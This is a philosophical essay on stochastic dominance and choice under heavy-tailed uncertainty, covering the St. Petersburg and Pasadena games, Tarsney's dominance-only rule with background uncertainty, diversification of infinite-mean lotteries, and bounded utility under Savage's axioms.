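Let S be the game's payoff and c the sure payoff. For a target x above c, the sure payoff falls short by x − c, and the game falls short on average by x − E[min(S, x)], where E[min(S, x)] is the game's mean when payoffs are capped at x. The sure payoff can dominate only if its shortfall never exceeds the game's average shortfall, which requires that the capped mean never exceed c. But with a cap of 2^m the capped mean is m + 1, which grows without limit. A sure 100, for example, fails for targets above 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. Agents whose utility rises in proportion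 to the payoff up to such a cap and is flat beyond it prefer the game, although their utility is concave and they therefore count as risk-averse.

An option cannot second-order dominate another with a higher mean, so no sure payoff can second-order dominate an option with an infinite mean. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) lists the moment conditions Peter Fishburn proved for dominance at order n among the field's most famous necessary conditions. A sure payoff c cannot dominate an infinite-mean option at any higher order n either, because the option's capped mean eventually exceeds (n − 1)c as the cap rises, which is enough to rule out dominance.

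The game cannot dominate a sure payoff above 2 at any order, because it sometimes pays less. So no higher order ranks the game against a sure 3, a sure 100 or a sure billion, and neither does first-order dominance.

Higher-order dominance can rank lotteries by riskiness if their lower tails are light, even for some lotteries with infinite means. For example, suppose a further coin toss adds 1 to the St. Petersburg payoff or subtracts 1 from it. The original game second-order dominates this noisier version. First-order dominance does not rank the two, because the noisier version is less likely to pay at least 2 but more likely to pay at least 3. If losses can be as extreme as those in Wilkinson's model, only first-order dominance still applies.

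### Verdicts on the standard games

The table compares first-order dominance with the expectation rule. Tarsney works through most of these cases. None of them includes background uncertainty, which can create further dominance relations.

| Comparison | Expectation rule | First-order dominance |
|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg plus 1 and St. Petersburg | tie | plus 1 is better |
| Altadena and Pasadena | no ranking | Altadena is better |
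| St. Petersburg and Pasadena | no ranking | St. Petersburg is better |
| St. Petersburg and Altadena | no ranking | silent |
| St. Petersburg, with or without the extra 1, and a sure 100 | the game is better | silent |
| Pasadena or Altadena and a sure 100 | no ranking | silent |

Adding 1 to every payoff makes each payoff level at least as likely to be reached, so the first two verdicts follow immediately. St. Petersburg dominates Pasadena because it never pays less when both games use the same coin tosses. The extra payoff of 1 prevents a similar verdict against Altadena, which pays at least 3 with probability 2/3, while St. Petersburg does so with probability 1/2.

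The St. Petersburg game has only a 1/64 chance of paying at least 100, but a sure 100 has no chance of reaching 101, so neither first-order dominates the other. The Pasadena game pays more than 100 only if the first heads comes on toss 11 or a later odd toss. That has a probability of 1 in 1,536, which is enough to prevent a sure 100 from first-order dominating the game.

Stochastic dominance doesn't require an agent to prefer one play of the St. Petersburg game to every sure finite payoff, which is a relief to anyone who finds that preference absurd. But it doesn't rank the game above a sure 2.01 either. When dominance ranks neither option above the other, whether an agent may choose freely depends on whether one treats dominance as the whole rule of choice.

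### Crossing tails

First-order dominance cannot rank two lotteries whose survival functions cross, and heavy tails make a crossing hard to avoid. Let A be the Pareto lottery with exponent 1 and a minimum payoff of 1, so that P(A > t) = 1/t for t ≥ 1. Let B be the Pareto lottery with exponent 0.5 and a minimum payoff of 0.0001, so that P(B > t) = 0.01/√t for t ≥ 0.0001. A always pays at least 1, while B pays more than 1 only once in a hundred plays. But the survival functions cross at t = 10,000, and the chance of a payoff above a million is one in a million with A and one in 100,000 with B, so A does not dominate B.

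In general, an option is never dominated by one with a lighter upper tail and never dominates one with a lighter lower tail, whatever its ordinary results are.

A difference in scale can prevent dominance just as a difference in exponent can. If we double every payoff of a standard Cauchy lottery and then add a billion, the new lottery has a higher chance of exceeding any level above minus a billion. It has a lower chance of exceeding any level below that, because doubling also doubled the largest losses. Neither lottery therefore dominates the other, even though the original has a chance of only about 3 in 10 billion of losing more than a billion. A rule that discounted very small probabilities in any way would surely favour the new lottery.

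### When an average is better than each of its parts

When lotteries have infinite means, dominance also has consequences that would be surprising for ordinary lotteries. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that any weighted average of independent Pareto lotteries with the same exponent of 1 or less first-order dominates a single one. The average is more likely than the single lottery to exceed any given payoff above the minimum.

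A special case shows why. Take two lotteries with exponent 1 and a minimum payoff of 1, and average them equally. Their average reaches x whenever either of them reaches 2x − 1, because the other pays at least 1. The probability that at least one does so is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

For every x above 1, this is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single lottery reaches x, because multiplying out reduces the inequality to x > 1. The average can also reach x in other ways, so the exact probability that it does so is higher, at 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²). For x = 10, this is 11.5%, against 10% for a single lottery.

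The average of identically distributed lotteries with finite means cannot first-order dominate any one of them, because it has the same mean as each lottery and dominance requires a higher one. Chen and colleagues show that, with finite means, the average can be at least as likely as a single lottery to exceed any given level only if all the lotteries always give the same payoff as each other. This constraint disappears without a finite mean. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that averaging independent, non-negative lotteries always raises the chance of exceeding levels near zero. In ordinary cases the average must be less likely than a single lottery to exceed some higher levels, but for some lotteries with infinite means the advantage holds at every level.

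Whatever its attitude to risk, every agent that respects dominance should spread its stake over several such lotteries if the payoffs are gains, and concentrate it on one if they are losses. For losses, a risk-averse expected utility maximiser can't rank the two options because both have an expected utility of minus infinity, but dominance still ranks them.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, extend the result to comparisons between portfolios. They show that the more evenly an agent spreads its stake, the more likely it is to exceed any given payoff. When Pareto means are finite, a more even spread gives second-order dominance, which is the usual argument for diversifying to reduce risk.

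The St. Petersburg game is less regular because its payoffs come in steps. The average of two independent tickets dominates a single ticket, but the average of three does not. A single ticket pays at least 8 with probability 25%, while the average of three is at least 8 with probability 61/256 (about 23.8%). A single ticket doesn't dominate the average of three either, because the average is more likely to exceed 2.

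The result also depends on the payoffs being bounded below. The report of earlier work by Chen and colleagues shows that averaging certain symmetric lotteries without finite means makes both large gains and large losses more likely, so dominance doesn't rank the average against a single lottery. There may therefore be no such advantage in the two-sided models of the distant future.

### An objection from anti-correlated tickets

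Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne used a related case in 2016 to argue against dominance. A coin toss decides which of two tickets pays 2. The other pays 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each ticket by itself is a St. Petersburg game. When the larger payoff is 2^k, the average of the two tickets is 1 + 2^(k−1). This average is 3 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on, so it has the same distribution as a St. Petersburg payoff plus 1.

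The average therefore dominates both tickets. It even dominates some lotteries that themselves dominate each ticket, such as the St. Petersburg game plus 1/2. Lauwers and Vallentyne find it implausible that the average of two options could be better than both of them. Tarsney replies that this intuition comes from finite cases and that we have no reason to extend it to infinite ones. Anyone who agrees that adding 1 to every payoff improves the St. Petersburg game should accept that the average is better.

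I think the reply is right about dominance, and the Pareto result supports it. The lotteries in that result are independent, so the improvement does not come from a contrived correlation, and we can check it level by level.

But the reply conflicts with a simple assumption about how values add up. Suppose that two tickets are worth the sum of their separate values, and that adding 1 to every payoff adds 1 to a lottery's value. If the St. Petersburg game has a finite value v, the two tickets are worth 2v by the first assumption. But together they always pay twice the average, so they are also worth 2(v + 1), which is 2 more. An agent has to give up either Stochasticism, which makes each ticket worth v, or the assumption that finite values of this kind add up. Tarsney keeps Stochasticism. Some theories that extend expected value keep additivity instead, which is one reason their supporters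 are willing to question dominance.

### Outcomes that cannot be compared

So far every payoff has been a real number, which makes any two outcomes comparable. Some philosophers deny that all the things an agent might care about are comparable. Russell shows that the usual definition of dominance fails when some outcomes are incomparable, because the rearrangement argument no longer works.

In Russell's example, Inga wants good coffee and a quiet café, and getting only coffee is neither better than, worse than, nor equally good as getting only quiet. The first café offers both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed, in which case Inga gets neither. The second offers both, only coffee, or only quiet, each with probability 1/3. The first café is more likely to offer both, and the two are equally likely to give an outcome at least as good as coffee alone, and likewise for quiet alone.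 So the first café dominates on the usual definition, but it is clearly the worse choice if getting neither is bad enough.

A natural repair is to compare the probabilities of upward-closed sets, which are sets that contain every outcome at least as good as any outcome already in them. The set containing coffee alone, quiet alone and both is upward-closed. Inga gets an outcome in this set with probability 2/3 at the first café and with certainty at the other, so the false dominance disappears.

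This repair still fails for some infinite sets of outcomes. Suppose Lexy cares about love infinitely more than money and sees a $100 bill on the ground. The amount of love will be a random number between 0 and 1 whether or not Lexy picks up the bill. Every upward-closed set has the same probability either way, because any threshold is in effect a threshold for love. The repaired definition therefore treats leaving the money as at least as good as taking it.

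Russell's solution returns to the idea behind the rearrangement. A dominates B if their outcomes can be paired, preserving each lottery's probabilities, so that A's outcome is always at least as good as B's. A strictly dominates B if, in addition, B does not dominate A. On the real numbers this is equivalent to the usual definition, so none of the results for heavy-tailed payoffs change.

It also preserves a verdict that Tarsney wants for incomparable outcomes. Suppose a and b are incomparable, a⁺ is slightly better than a, and b⁺ is slightly better than b. Then an even chance of a⁺ or b⁺ is better than an even chance of a or b, as it should be, because we can pair a⁺ with a and b⁺ with b.

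## Using dominance as the whole rule of choice

The dominance-only rule forbids dominated options and permits everything else. Tarsney defended it in the 2020 version of *Exceeding Expectations* and knew of only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski.

The rule seems to permit far too much. Suppose that only lives saved matter, and that one option saves 1,000 people with probability 0.5 while another saves 10 people with probability 0.51. Neither dominates, because the second is slightly more likely to save anyone, so the rule permits either. Tarsney agrees that a complete theory of choice should reject the second option. The defence is that real agents hardly ever face such a choice in isolation, because they are also uncertain about many other things they care about. This uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value dominate.

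Tarsney later published a revised version in *Noûs*, titled *Expected Value, to a Point*, with a more modest conclusion. In this version, dominance justifies maximising expected value in ordinary cases but permits departures when the advantage in expected value depends on very small probabilities. This rules out maximising expected moral value as a matter of principle, but not maximising the expectation of some other increasing function of moral value. The 2020 paper had offered similar conclusions as fallbacks, while defending the stronger claim that rational choice under uncertainty requires only avoiding dominated options.

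### Methuselah's box

In Tarsney's main example, Methuselah is the only sentient being that will ever exist, and he will make only one choice. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expectation, at 150 years, but neither option dominates the other. Tarsney finds it obvious that Methuselah may choose either. Methuselah can't appeal to how the gamble would average out over many choices, because he makes only one.

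Now add a box that will draw a random number after he has chosen. If the number is positive, he gets that many extra years of happy life, and if it is negative, that many years of unhappy life, which cancel happy ones. The number comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, whose density is

β(x) = e^(−|x|/b) / (2b).

This distribution has a sharp peak with an exponential tail on each side. The scale b, which is 10,000 in the example, sets its width.

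With the box, the safe option no longer guarantees 100 years, because the box may take them away. The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of ending up with at least 100 years, and a better chance of reaching any other level too. It therefore dominates. (A much tamer box would do. A scale of about 1,600 is already enough.)

Tarsney divides an option's total payoff into a simple payoff, which comes from the option itself, and a background payoff, which the agent receives whatever it chooses. The total must be the sum of the two, and the background payoff must be independent of both the choice and the simple payoff. For someone choosing an investment fund, the simple payoff might be the fund's value at retirement and the background payoff the value of everything else they will own. For someone who cares about the total value of the world, the background payoff is all the value that the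 choice does not affect.

The assumption that payoffs add singles out a numerical scale, which dominance alone cannot do because it depends only on the order of the total payoffs. If the two parts of the total add on some scale, that scale is unique apart from its zero and unit, and background uncertainty makes agents behave as if they were risk-neutral on that scale. For someone who cares only about lifetime income, the scale is money, whatever their utility function for money.

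### Why spreading out the background helps

Compared with doing nothing, a gamble that pays 2 or −1 at even odds can change whether the total payoff reaches any given level x. If the background payoff is below x by no more than 2, winning lifts the total to x or above. If the background payoff is at least x but less than x + 1, losing pushes the total below x. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x if the background payoff is more likely to fall in the interval of length 2 just below x than in the interval of length 1 just above it.

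The lower stretch is twice as long as the upper one. If the background density never changes by more than a factor of 2 within 3 units, the lower stretch also contains more probability for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem generalises this argument. For options A and B, let Δ(x) be A's chance of a simple payoff of at least x minus B's. Let U be the total area where Δ is positive and D the total area where it is negative, so that U − D is the difference between their expectations. Finally, let r be the largest ratio between the background densities at any two points no further apart than the best and worst simple payoffs. Then

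if U/D > r, A dominates B.

For the gamble of 2 or −1, U = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and D = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which gives the factor of 2 again. In the proof, the change in the chance of reaching a total of v is an average of Δ, weighted by the background density over a window as long as the range of simple payoffs. If the lowest density in that window is m, the gains contribute at least mU and the losses at most rmD, so the gains exceed the losses if U > rD.

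Stretching the background horizontally brings r closer to 1, provided that the density's proportional rate of change is bounded. Tarsney says that a background meeting this condition has large tails. Exponential tails are just heavy enough, and heavier tails, such as Cauchy tails, also qualify. If the simple payoffs have a bounded range, stretching such a background far enough will make the option with the higher expectation dominate. When the middle half of the background is ten times as wide as the range of simple payoffs, r is about 1.15 for a Laplace background and 1.22 for a Cauchy one.

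A normal background fails the condition however wide it is, because its density falls by larger and larger factors at each step into the tail. Deep in the left tail, the stretch just above x contains far more probability than the longer one below it, so the possible loss of 1 outweighs the possible gain of 2 and the gamble does not dominate.

### Why long shots are harder to require

The Necessity Theorem sets a limit. A dominates B only if

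max Δ(x) > max over v of the losses at v,

where the losses at v are the average of the negative part of Δ, weighted by the background density around v. To dominate, A's gains must at least match its losses at every v. But the gains at v are themselves an average, so they cannot exceed the largest value of Δ.

Suppose we repeatedly divide the probability of a prize by a thousand and multiply its size by a thousand. The expected value stays the same, but the largest value of Δ eventually becomes tiny, while the losses on the other side of the inequality do not. The long shot then stops dominating, and if its probability is too small, no increase in the prize can restore its dominance.

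Tarsney illustrates this with a Laplace background that has 95% of its probability within 500 units of zero, so b is about 166.9. One unit is the value of saving one life. A gamble loses one life with probability 0.5 and yields a prize with probability p. The table gives the p above which the gamble beats doing nothing. The last column uses a Cauchy background with the same 95% range instead.

| Prize | Expected value | Dominance, Laplace background | Dominance, Cauchy background |
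|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25226 | 0.25969 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030047 | 0.009452 |

For the small prize, the dominance-only rule almost coincides with maximising expected value. For the large prize, it requires a probability 12 times higher than expected value maximisation does with a Laplace background, and 38 times higher with a Cauchy one. In the Laplace case, raising the prize above 2,000 barely lowers the required probability, because it can never fall below 0.5(e^(1/b) − 1), which equals the threshold at 2,000 to five significant figures (0.0030047).

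The Cauchy background gives weaker requirements than the Laplace despite its heavier tails. Tarsney concludes that the weight of the tails matters little once they are heavy enough, but the comparison depends on how one matches the two distributions. Their 95% ranges are equal, but the middle half of the Laplace distribution spans about 231 units and that of the Cauchy only about 79. Losses most often push outcomes below a given level near a sharp peak, so a narrower middle makes dominance harder to achieve.

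The width of the middle half (the interquartile range) also gives a rule of thumb. Suppose one option saves s lives for certain, and a second has a probability p of some astronomically large benefit. The second option can dominate only if p is above roughly s divided by the interquartile range. If s is 10 and the range is a billion lives, p must be above about one in 100 million. If the choice is between saving 100 lives and reducing the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, the range would have to be well above 100 billion lives before the second option was likely to dominate.

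### The same effect in economics

Economists independently found the same effect. Pomatto and colleagues proved that if X and Y have finite means and X's mean is higher, there is some independent background Z for which X + Z dominates Y + Z. The payoffs of X and Y may be unbounded, which Tarsney's theorem does not allow, but Z has to be chosen to suit the pair. Adding more independent noise preserves the dominance, so a single background can rank any finite list of lotteries by expectation, provided the lotteries have different means and all their moments are finite.

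Their backgrounds look ordinary. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 at even odds, one background that makes accepting stochastically dominate declining is a mixture of 99% a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500 and 1% a component that supplies the thick tails. The mixture's overall standard deviation is $3,525. The 1% component is essential because normal noise alone is not enough.

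The theorem also supports expected value more directly. Suppose an agent assigns a number to every lottery whose moments are all finite, never gives a dominated lottery the higher number, assigns 1 to a sure payoff of 1, and values two independent lotteries together at the sum of their separate values. Pomatto and colleagues show that the number must be the expectation. If X has a higher mean than Y, some Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z, so X and Z together are worth at least as much as Y and Z together. Subtracting the value of Z from both sides shows that X is worth at least as much as Y. An agent that follows only the dominance rule avoids this conclusion because it does not have to assign values to lotteries.

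Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, replaced the specially built background with a simple test. The test uses a measure of a gamble's riskiness due to Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano, which is the number R that solves

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1.

The size of a background is the reciprocal of the greatest proportional rate at which its density rises. For a Laplace background, this is the scale parameter b. If a gamble has a limited range and a positive expectation, and R is no greater than the size of the background, accepting the gamble dominates refusing it.

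By this test, anyone who respects dominance should accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 if their other wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $156. For an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, a standard deviation of $7,785 is enough. Yet in a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down the second gamble when asked about it hypothetically. Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory can combine aversion to small risks, respect for dominance and attention to background risk. They favour the explanation that people evaluate each gamble separately from everything else they own. So this research gives no reason to think that people already follow Tarsney's rule with their background risk in mind, though Tarsney's claim is about how they should choose.

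### A required price for the St. Petersburg game

With a Laplace background, the test of Mu and colleagues is exact. An agent's total payoff can fall below a sufficiently low level only if the background payoff lands in its left tail. In that tail, the chance of a background payoff of s or less is 0.5e^(s/b), so adding a fixed payoff of x multiplies the chance of falling below the level by e^(−x/b). A gamble X with random payoffs multiplies it by E[e^(−X/b)]. If this factor is above 1, the gamble makes very low totals more likely, so it cannot dominate doing nothing. If the factor is 1 or less, and X has a limited range and a positive expectation, the test shows that the gamble dominates doing nothing.

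For the gamble of 2 or −1 at even odds, accepting dominates declining once b reaches about 2.08. The factor-of-2 condition requires b to be at least 4.33, so it is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

The same calculation gives the price that the rule requires an agent to pay for a St. Petersburg ticket. Let X be the ticket's payoff and c its price. Buying the ticket can dominate keeping the money only if E[e^(−X/b)] is no greater than e^(−c/b), and therefore only if

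c ≤ −b ln E[e^(−X/b)].

With b = 166.9, the expectation is the sum of 2^−k × e^(−2^k/166.9) over every toss k, which comes to 0.95507. Its logarithm is −0.04597, so the highest price is about 7.67.

The agent must actually pay any price below this. For each such price, some shortened ticket that stops after finitely many tosses already passes the test, and the full ticket is better still. Tarsney had noted that large-tailed background uncertainty gives the ticket a minimum price, without calculating it for a particular background. The price rises very slowly as the background widens:

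| Scale b of the Laplace background | Highest required price |
|---|---|
| 166.9 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1 million | 20.0 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 |

Each doubling of the background's scale b adds about 1 to the highest price the rule requires the agent to pay, because roughly one more possible toss then contributes nearly its full expected value. Without any background, the rule requires the agent to pay up to 2, the least the ticket can return. For the rule to require a price of 100, b would have to be about 10^30.

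These prices seem reasonable and, unlike many proposals for handling the game, do not depend on a particular utility function. But they are only the prices at which dominance forbids refusing to play.

### The rule never forbids the ticket in favour of a sure payoff

No background can make a sure payoff dominate the St. Petersburg game, so the rule never forbids buying a ticket, even at a ridiculous price. If two options share a background, the area between their survival functions, counted as negative where the second is higher, equals the difference between the means of their simple payoffs. Independent noise changes where this area lies but not its total.

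A sure 100 does not dominate the ticket, even when a background is added to both. Without a background, the sure payoff's survival function is higher between 2 and 100, by a total area of about 92, and the ticket's is higher beyond 100, by an infinite area. With a background, the sure payoff's advantages still add up to at most about 92, and its disadvantages are still infinite. There must therefore be some levels that the sure payoff is less likely than the ticket to reach, which rules out dominance. The argument uses only areas and probabilities, so it works even for backgrounds that have no mean.

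The same holds at any price, not just 100, because a St. Petersburg ticket still has an infinite mean after the price is subtracted, and no option with a finite mean can dominate it. With b = 166.9, an agent must buy the ticket at a price of 7, may buy or refuse it at 8, and may still buy it at a trillion. The rule can forbid buying the ticket only when the agent has an alternative with an infinite or undefined mean, such as a ticket that pays 1 more.

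The rule's implications are at least as uncomfortable when an agent has to pay out the St. Petersburg prizes instead of receiving them, and can buy its way out. Because the Laplace distribution is symmetric, the rule requires the agent to pay any price up to 7.67 to escape, but permits it to keep an infinite expected loss instead of paying 8.

Background uncertainty can therefore make a permissible gamble with a higher expectation obligatory, but never impermissible. This fits Tarsney's starting intuition that declining a long shot is reasonable, not that accepting one is irrational. Anyone who thinks it is a mistake to give up a trillion for a game that usually pays 2 or 4 needs another rule.

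The argument does not carry over directly to the Pasadena game, where both areas are infinite and the difference between them is undefined.

### Distant galaxies and local choices

The rule has a strange consequence for anyone who cares about total value. Whether they must take a risk to save lives on Earth can depend on how uncertain they are about the welfare of beings in galaxies they will never affect.

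Tarsney replies that Methuselah's box already makes this intelligible. A utilitarian named Alice can either do good equal to 100 happy years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of doing good equal to 1,500. Her uncertainty about the rest of the universe has the same distribution as the number from the box. As a utilitarian, she doesn't care whether the years go to her, to one other person or to many people far away. So if the box gives Methuselah a decisive reason to gamble, Alice's uncertainty about the universe gives her one too.

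This seems right for Alice, but the reply is weaker for people who do not add up all the value in the world when deciding what to do. Tarsney thinks that even someone who cares only about one village is usually more uncertain about the village's overall future than about the stakes of any single choice there. That is plausible for small choices, but the village's future provides much less background uncertainty for large ones.

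Independence is a more serious difficulty, because many of the facts that make total value uncertain also affect what an option is worth. Suppose a project gains 2 if insects matter morally and loses 1 if they do not, and each is equally likely. Suppose also that total value in the universe is a thousand times more spread out if insects matter. Near the centre of the narrower distribution, the possible loss of 1 moves about 500 times as much probability downwards as the possible gain of 2 moves upwards. The project therefore does not dominate doing nothing, even though its expected value is higher and the background is very uncertain overall. Tarsney's theorems assume independence, so they do not apply to such cases.

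### How wide the background really is

As background uncertainty widens, the rule requires agents to take gambles with smaller chances of success. Tarsney thinks the interquartile range of our uncertainty about total value is at least a billion lives, and perhaps much larger. If it were 10^30 lives, a 10^−28 chance of a large enough benefit could dominate saving 10 lives for certain. The rule would then require an agent to take that gamble, even though it has been advertised as a way to resist such gambles.

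Tarsney does not see this as a problem. He argues that the case for rejecting dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about tiny probabilities, so if a long shot turns out to dominate, we have discovered an unexpectedly good reason to take it. This is a fair reply to the charge that the rule is implausible, but it weakens the claim that the rule usefully separates ordinary choices from extreme ones, because nobody can estimate the width of the background to within many orders of magnitude.

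Uncertainty about the background's width makes the rule more permissive than one might expect. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that its background is Laplace with a scale of a billion, but has a 1% credence that the scale is only 1,000, with the same centre. Its overall background is then a mixture of the two, with the tails of the wide distribution but a peak that comes mostly from the narrow one. Under the narrow distribution, the background has a 1 in 200 chance of landing in a given stretch of length 10 next to the centre, so under the mixture the chance is about 1 in 20,000. By the Necessity Theorem, a long shot must therefore have a probability of at least about 1 in 20,000 to dominate a sure 10. With the wide background alone, a probability of 1 in 100 million would have been enough.

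If the agent cannot assign probabilities to the candidate backgrounds, a commenter on the forum post *Layman's summary of resolving pascallian decision problems* suggests that option A's dominance under at least one plausible background is a reason to prefer A. That principle would bring back most of what the rule was supposed to avoid. Pomatto and colleagues proved that when two options have different finite means, some background makes the one with the higher mean dominate, and no background makes the other dominate. An agent that took enough backgrounds seriously would therefore end up maximising expected value, even when that meant choosing long shots.

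### Is anything else irrational?

When background uncertainty is narrow compared with the stakes, the rule is still as permissive as it first appeared. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. Sempere instead proposes maximising expected value where possible and using dominance as a backup where expected values fail.

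Tarsney can reply that standard expected utility theory is not much stricter about any single choice, since each option maximises expected utility under some increasing utility function unless the other dominates it. Unlike the dominance-only rule, however, the theory's axioms require an agent's attitudes to risk to be consistent across choices. An agent who follows only dominance can refuse a gamble in the morning and accept the same one in the afternoon for no reason. Whether this exposes the agent to a series of choices that leaves it worse off is a separate question.

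Sempere's proposal is attractive as long as expectations usually exist. But any credence in a model like Wilkinson's leaves every option's total payoff without a defined expectation, so the backup rule applies to every choice. To keep expected value as the main rule, we would need a way to cancel the shared background before taking expectations.

Work by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, the economist Dean Spears and Tarsney supports another objection to the dominance-only rule. The rule leaves most pairs of lotteries unranked, which is naturally read as meaning that neither lottery is better. The three argue against many forms of incomparability, both between outcomes and between lotteries, from two main principles. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery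 is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects, in a restricted sense of stochastic dominance, and gives everyone else equally good ones.

The two principles can conflict if outcomes are incomparable. Suppose lives a and b are incomparable, a⁺ is slightly better than a but still incomparable with b, and b⁺ is slightly better than b but still incomparable with a. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether two people both get a⁺ or both get b⁺. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets a and which gets b. Each person has better prospects in the first lottery, so the second principle implies that it is better. But compared with either outcome of the second lottery, each outcome of the first is better for one person and incomparable for the other. If that makes the outcomes themselves incomparable, the first principle implies that the first lottery is not better.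 Someone who accepts both principles has to deny that lives can be incomparable in this way, or explain why the combined outcomes are comparable.

Tarsney's 2020 paper lists the ability to handle incomparable outcomes as one advantage of the dominance-only rule over expected value, but that advantage is worth less if few outcomes are incomparable. The second principle is also a problem for the rule when every outcome is a number. Suppose one option gives two people either 21 each or 1 each, depending on a fair coin toss. The other option gives 20 to one of them and nothing to the other, with the coin deciding who gets the 20. Each person's prospects under the first option dominate their prospects under the second. But the total is equally likely to be 42 or 2 under the first option and is always 20 under the second, so neither total dominates the other. An agent that applies the rule to total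 welfare may therefore choose the option that gives both people worse prospects.

Background uncertainty resolves this case because the first option has the higher expected total. A Laplace background with a scale of 100 is enough to make that option dominate. If the payoffs were a thousand times larger, the background would have to be a thousand times wider. A defender of the rule could also say that it concerns what an agent may choose, not which lottery is better, but would then have to explain why an agent may knowingly choose the worse lottery.

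## Bounding the utility function

The dominance-only rule does not rank a St. Petersburg ticket against a guaranteed payoff of one trillion. But an agent that maximises the expectation of a bounded utility function u(x), where x is the payoff, ranks every pair of lotteries.

### Filling in what dominance leaves out

Because u is strictly increasing, the agent ranks sure payoffs just as before. u is also bounded, so every lottery has a finite expected utility, even the Pasadena game and the Cauchy distribution, and the agent can compare any two lotteries. The agent also never chooses a dominated option, since the dominating option has higher expected utility under every bounded, strictly increasing function.

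A bounded utility function ranks the options that stochastic dominance leaves unranked, so it is one way of completing the dominance ordering. Different bounded functions rank those options differently.

A simple function for payoffs of zero or more is

u(x) = x/(x + c),

which rises from 0 towards 1 and reaches 1/2 at x = c. The St. Petersburg game pays 2^k with probability 2^−k, so its expected utility is

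1/(2 + c) + 1/(4 + c) + 1/(8 + c) + …

With c = 100, the sum is about 0.0616. A sure payoff of about 6.6 has the same utility, so the ticket is worth about 6.6 to this agent.

Prizes far below c each add almost 1/c to the sum, and prizes far above c add almost nothing. About log2(c) of the prizes are below c, so the ticket is worth roughly log2(c). For large c, a closer estimate is log2(c) − 1/2.

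| c | Worth of a St. Petersburg ticket |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 million | 19.4 |
| 1 billion | 29.4 |
| 10^30 | 99.2 |

These values are close to the prices that a dominance-only agent must pay given a Laplace background of similar scale, because the formula for those prices, −b ln E[e^(−X/b)], also gives the sure payoff that is exactly as good as the ticket for an agent whose utility function is 1 − e^(−x/b), which is bounded above. The dominance-only agent may also pay more than this, but the expected utility maximiser must refuse to.

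To cover negative payoffs as well, we can use x/(|x| + c), which runs from −1 to 1. With c = 100, the Pasadena game is then worth the same as a sure payoff of about 0.68. The order in which we add the terms no longer matters, because the gains and the losses each have a finite total.

### Savage's seventh axiom

Deriving a bound from general principles of rational preference makes a stronger case for it than pointing to the sensible prices it gives. Russell and Isaacs, whose own view ends up close to bounded utility, find most of the usual arguments for it underwhelming. They especially distrust intuitions about enormous payoffs, and cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000.

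Leonard Savage's system of 1954 is the classic example. As *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* explains, it derives both probability and utility from preferences, where the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Savage has seven axioms about preferences among acts, and four of them matter most here:

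- P1: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts agree outside some event, only their outcomes within that event affect which is better.
- P6: the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as it likes, so it can in effect toss a coin any number of times.
- P7: if an act is at least as good as every outcome that a second act could have, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at most" for "at least", and given any event.

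If utility had no upper limit, we could build an act G that works like the St. Petersburg game, with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let G⁺ be the same act with a slightly better outcome if the first toss lands heads. Both acts are better than any sure outcome, because versions that stop after enough tosses are already better than it. So G is at least as good as every possible outcome of G⁺, and by P7 it is at least as good as G⁺. But G⁺ differs from G only if the first toss lands heads, and its outcome is then better, so by the sure-thing principle G⁺ is better than G. This contradiction shows that the axioms exclude unbounded utility.

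Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits this discovery to Peter Fishburn and Savage, and says that Savage had not foreseen it when choosing the axioms. A critic could therefore argue that one of the axioms is stronger than Savage intended.

### The sure-thing principle for countably many cases

Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle is easier to assess than P7. It applies to any division of the possibilities into finitely or countably many mutually exclusive events, each with positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also better given at least one event, then B is better overall. With only finitely many events, this is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle.

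Risk-neutral agents with unbounded utility violate this principle. Suppose such an agent compares two St. Petersburg tickets, A and B, whose payoffs depend on separate coins. Whatever A pays, the sum is finite, so the agent would then prefer the unplayed B, which has an infinite expected payoff. By the principle, B is therefore better than A. But the same reasoning about B's payoff makes A better than B.

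Such an agent also has reason to avoid information. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B plus 50, which it prefers. It knows that if it learned B's result, whatever that was, it would refuse the swap. It would therefore rather commit itself now than decide with more knowledge. For the same reason it would reject the advice of a friend who has the same beliefs and preferences but has seen the result. (Russell and Isaacs also describe sequences of choices that lead such agents to a sure loss.)

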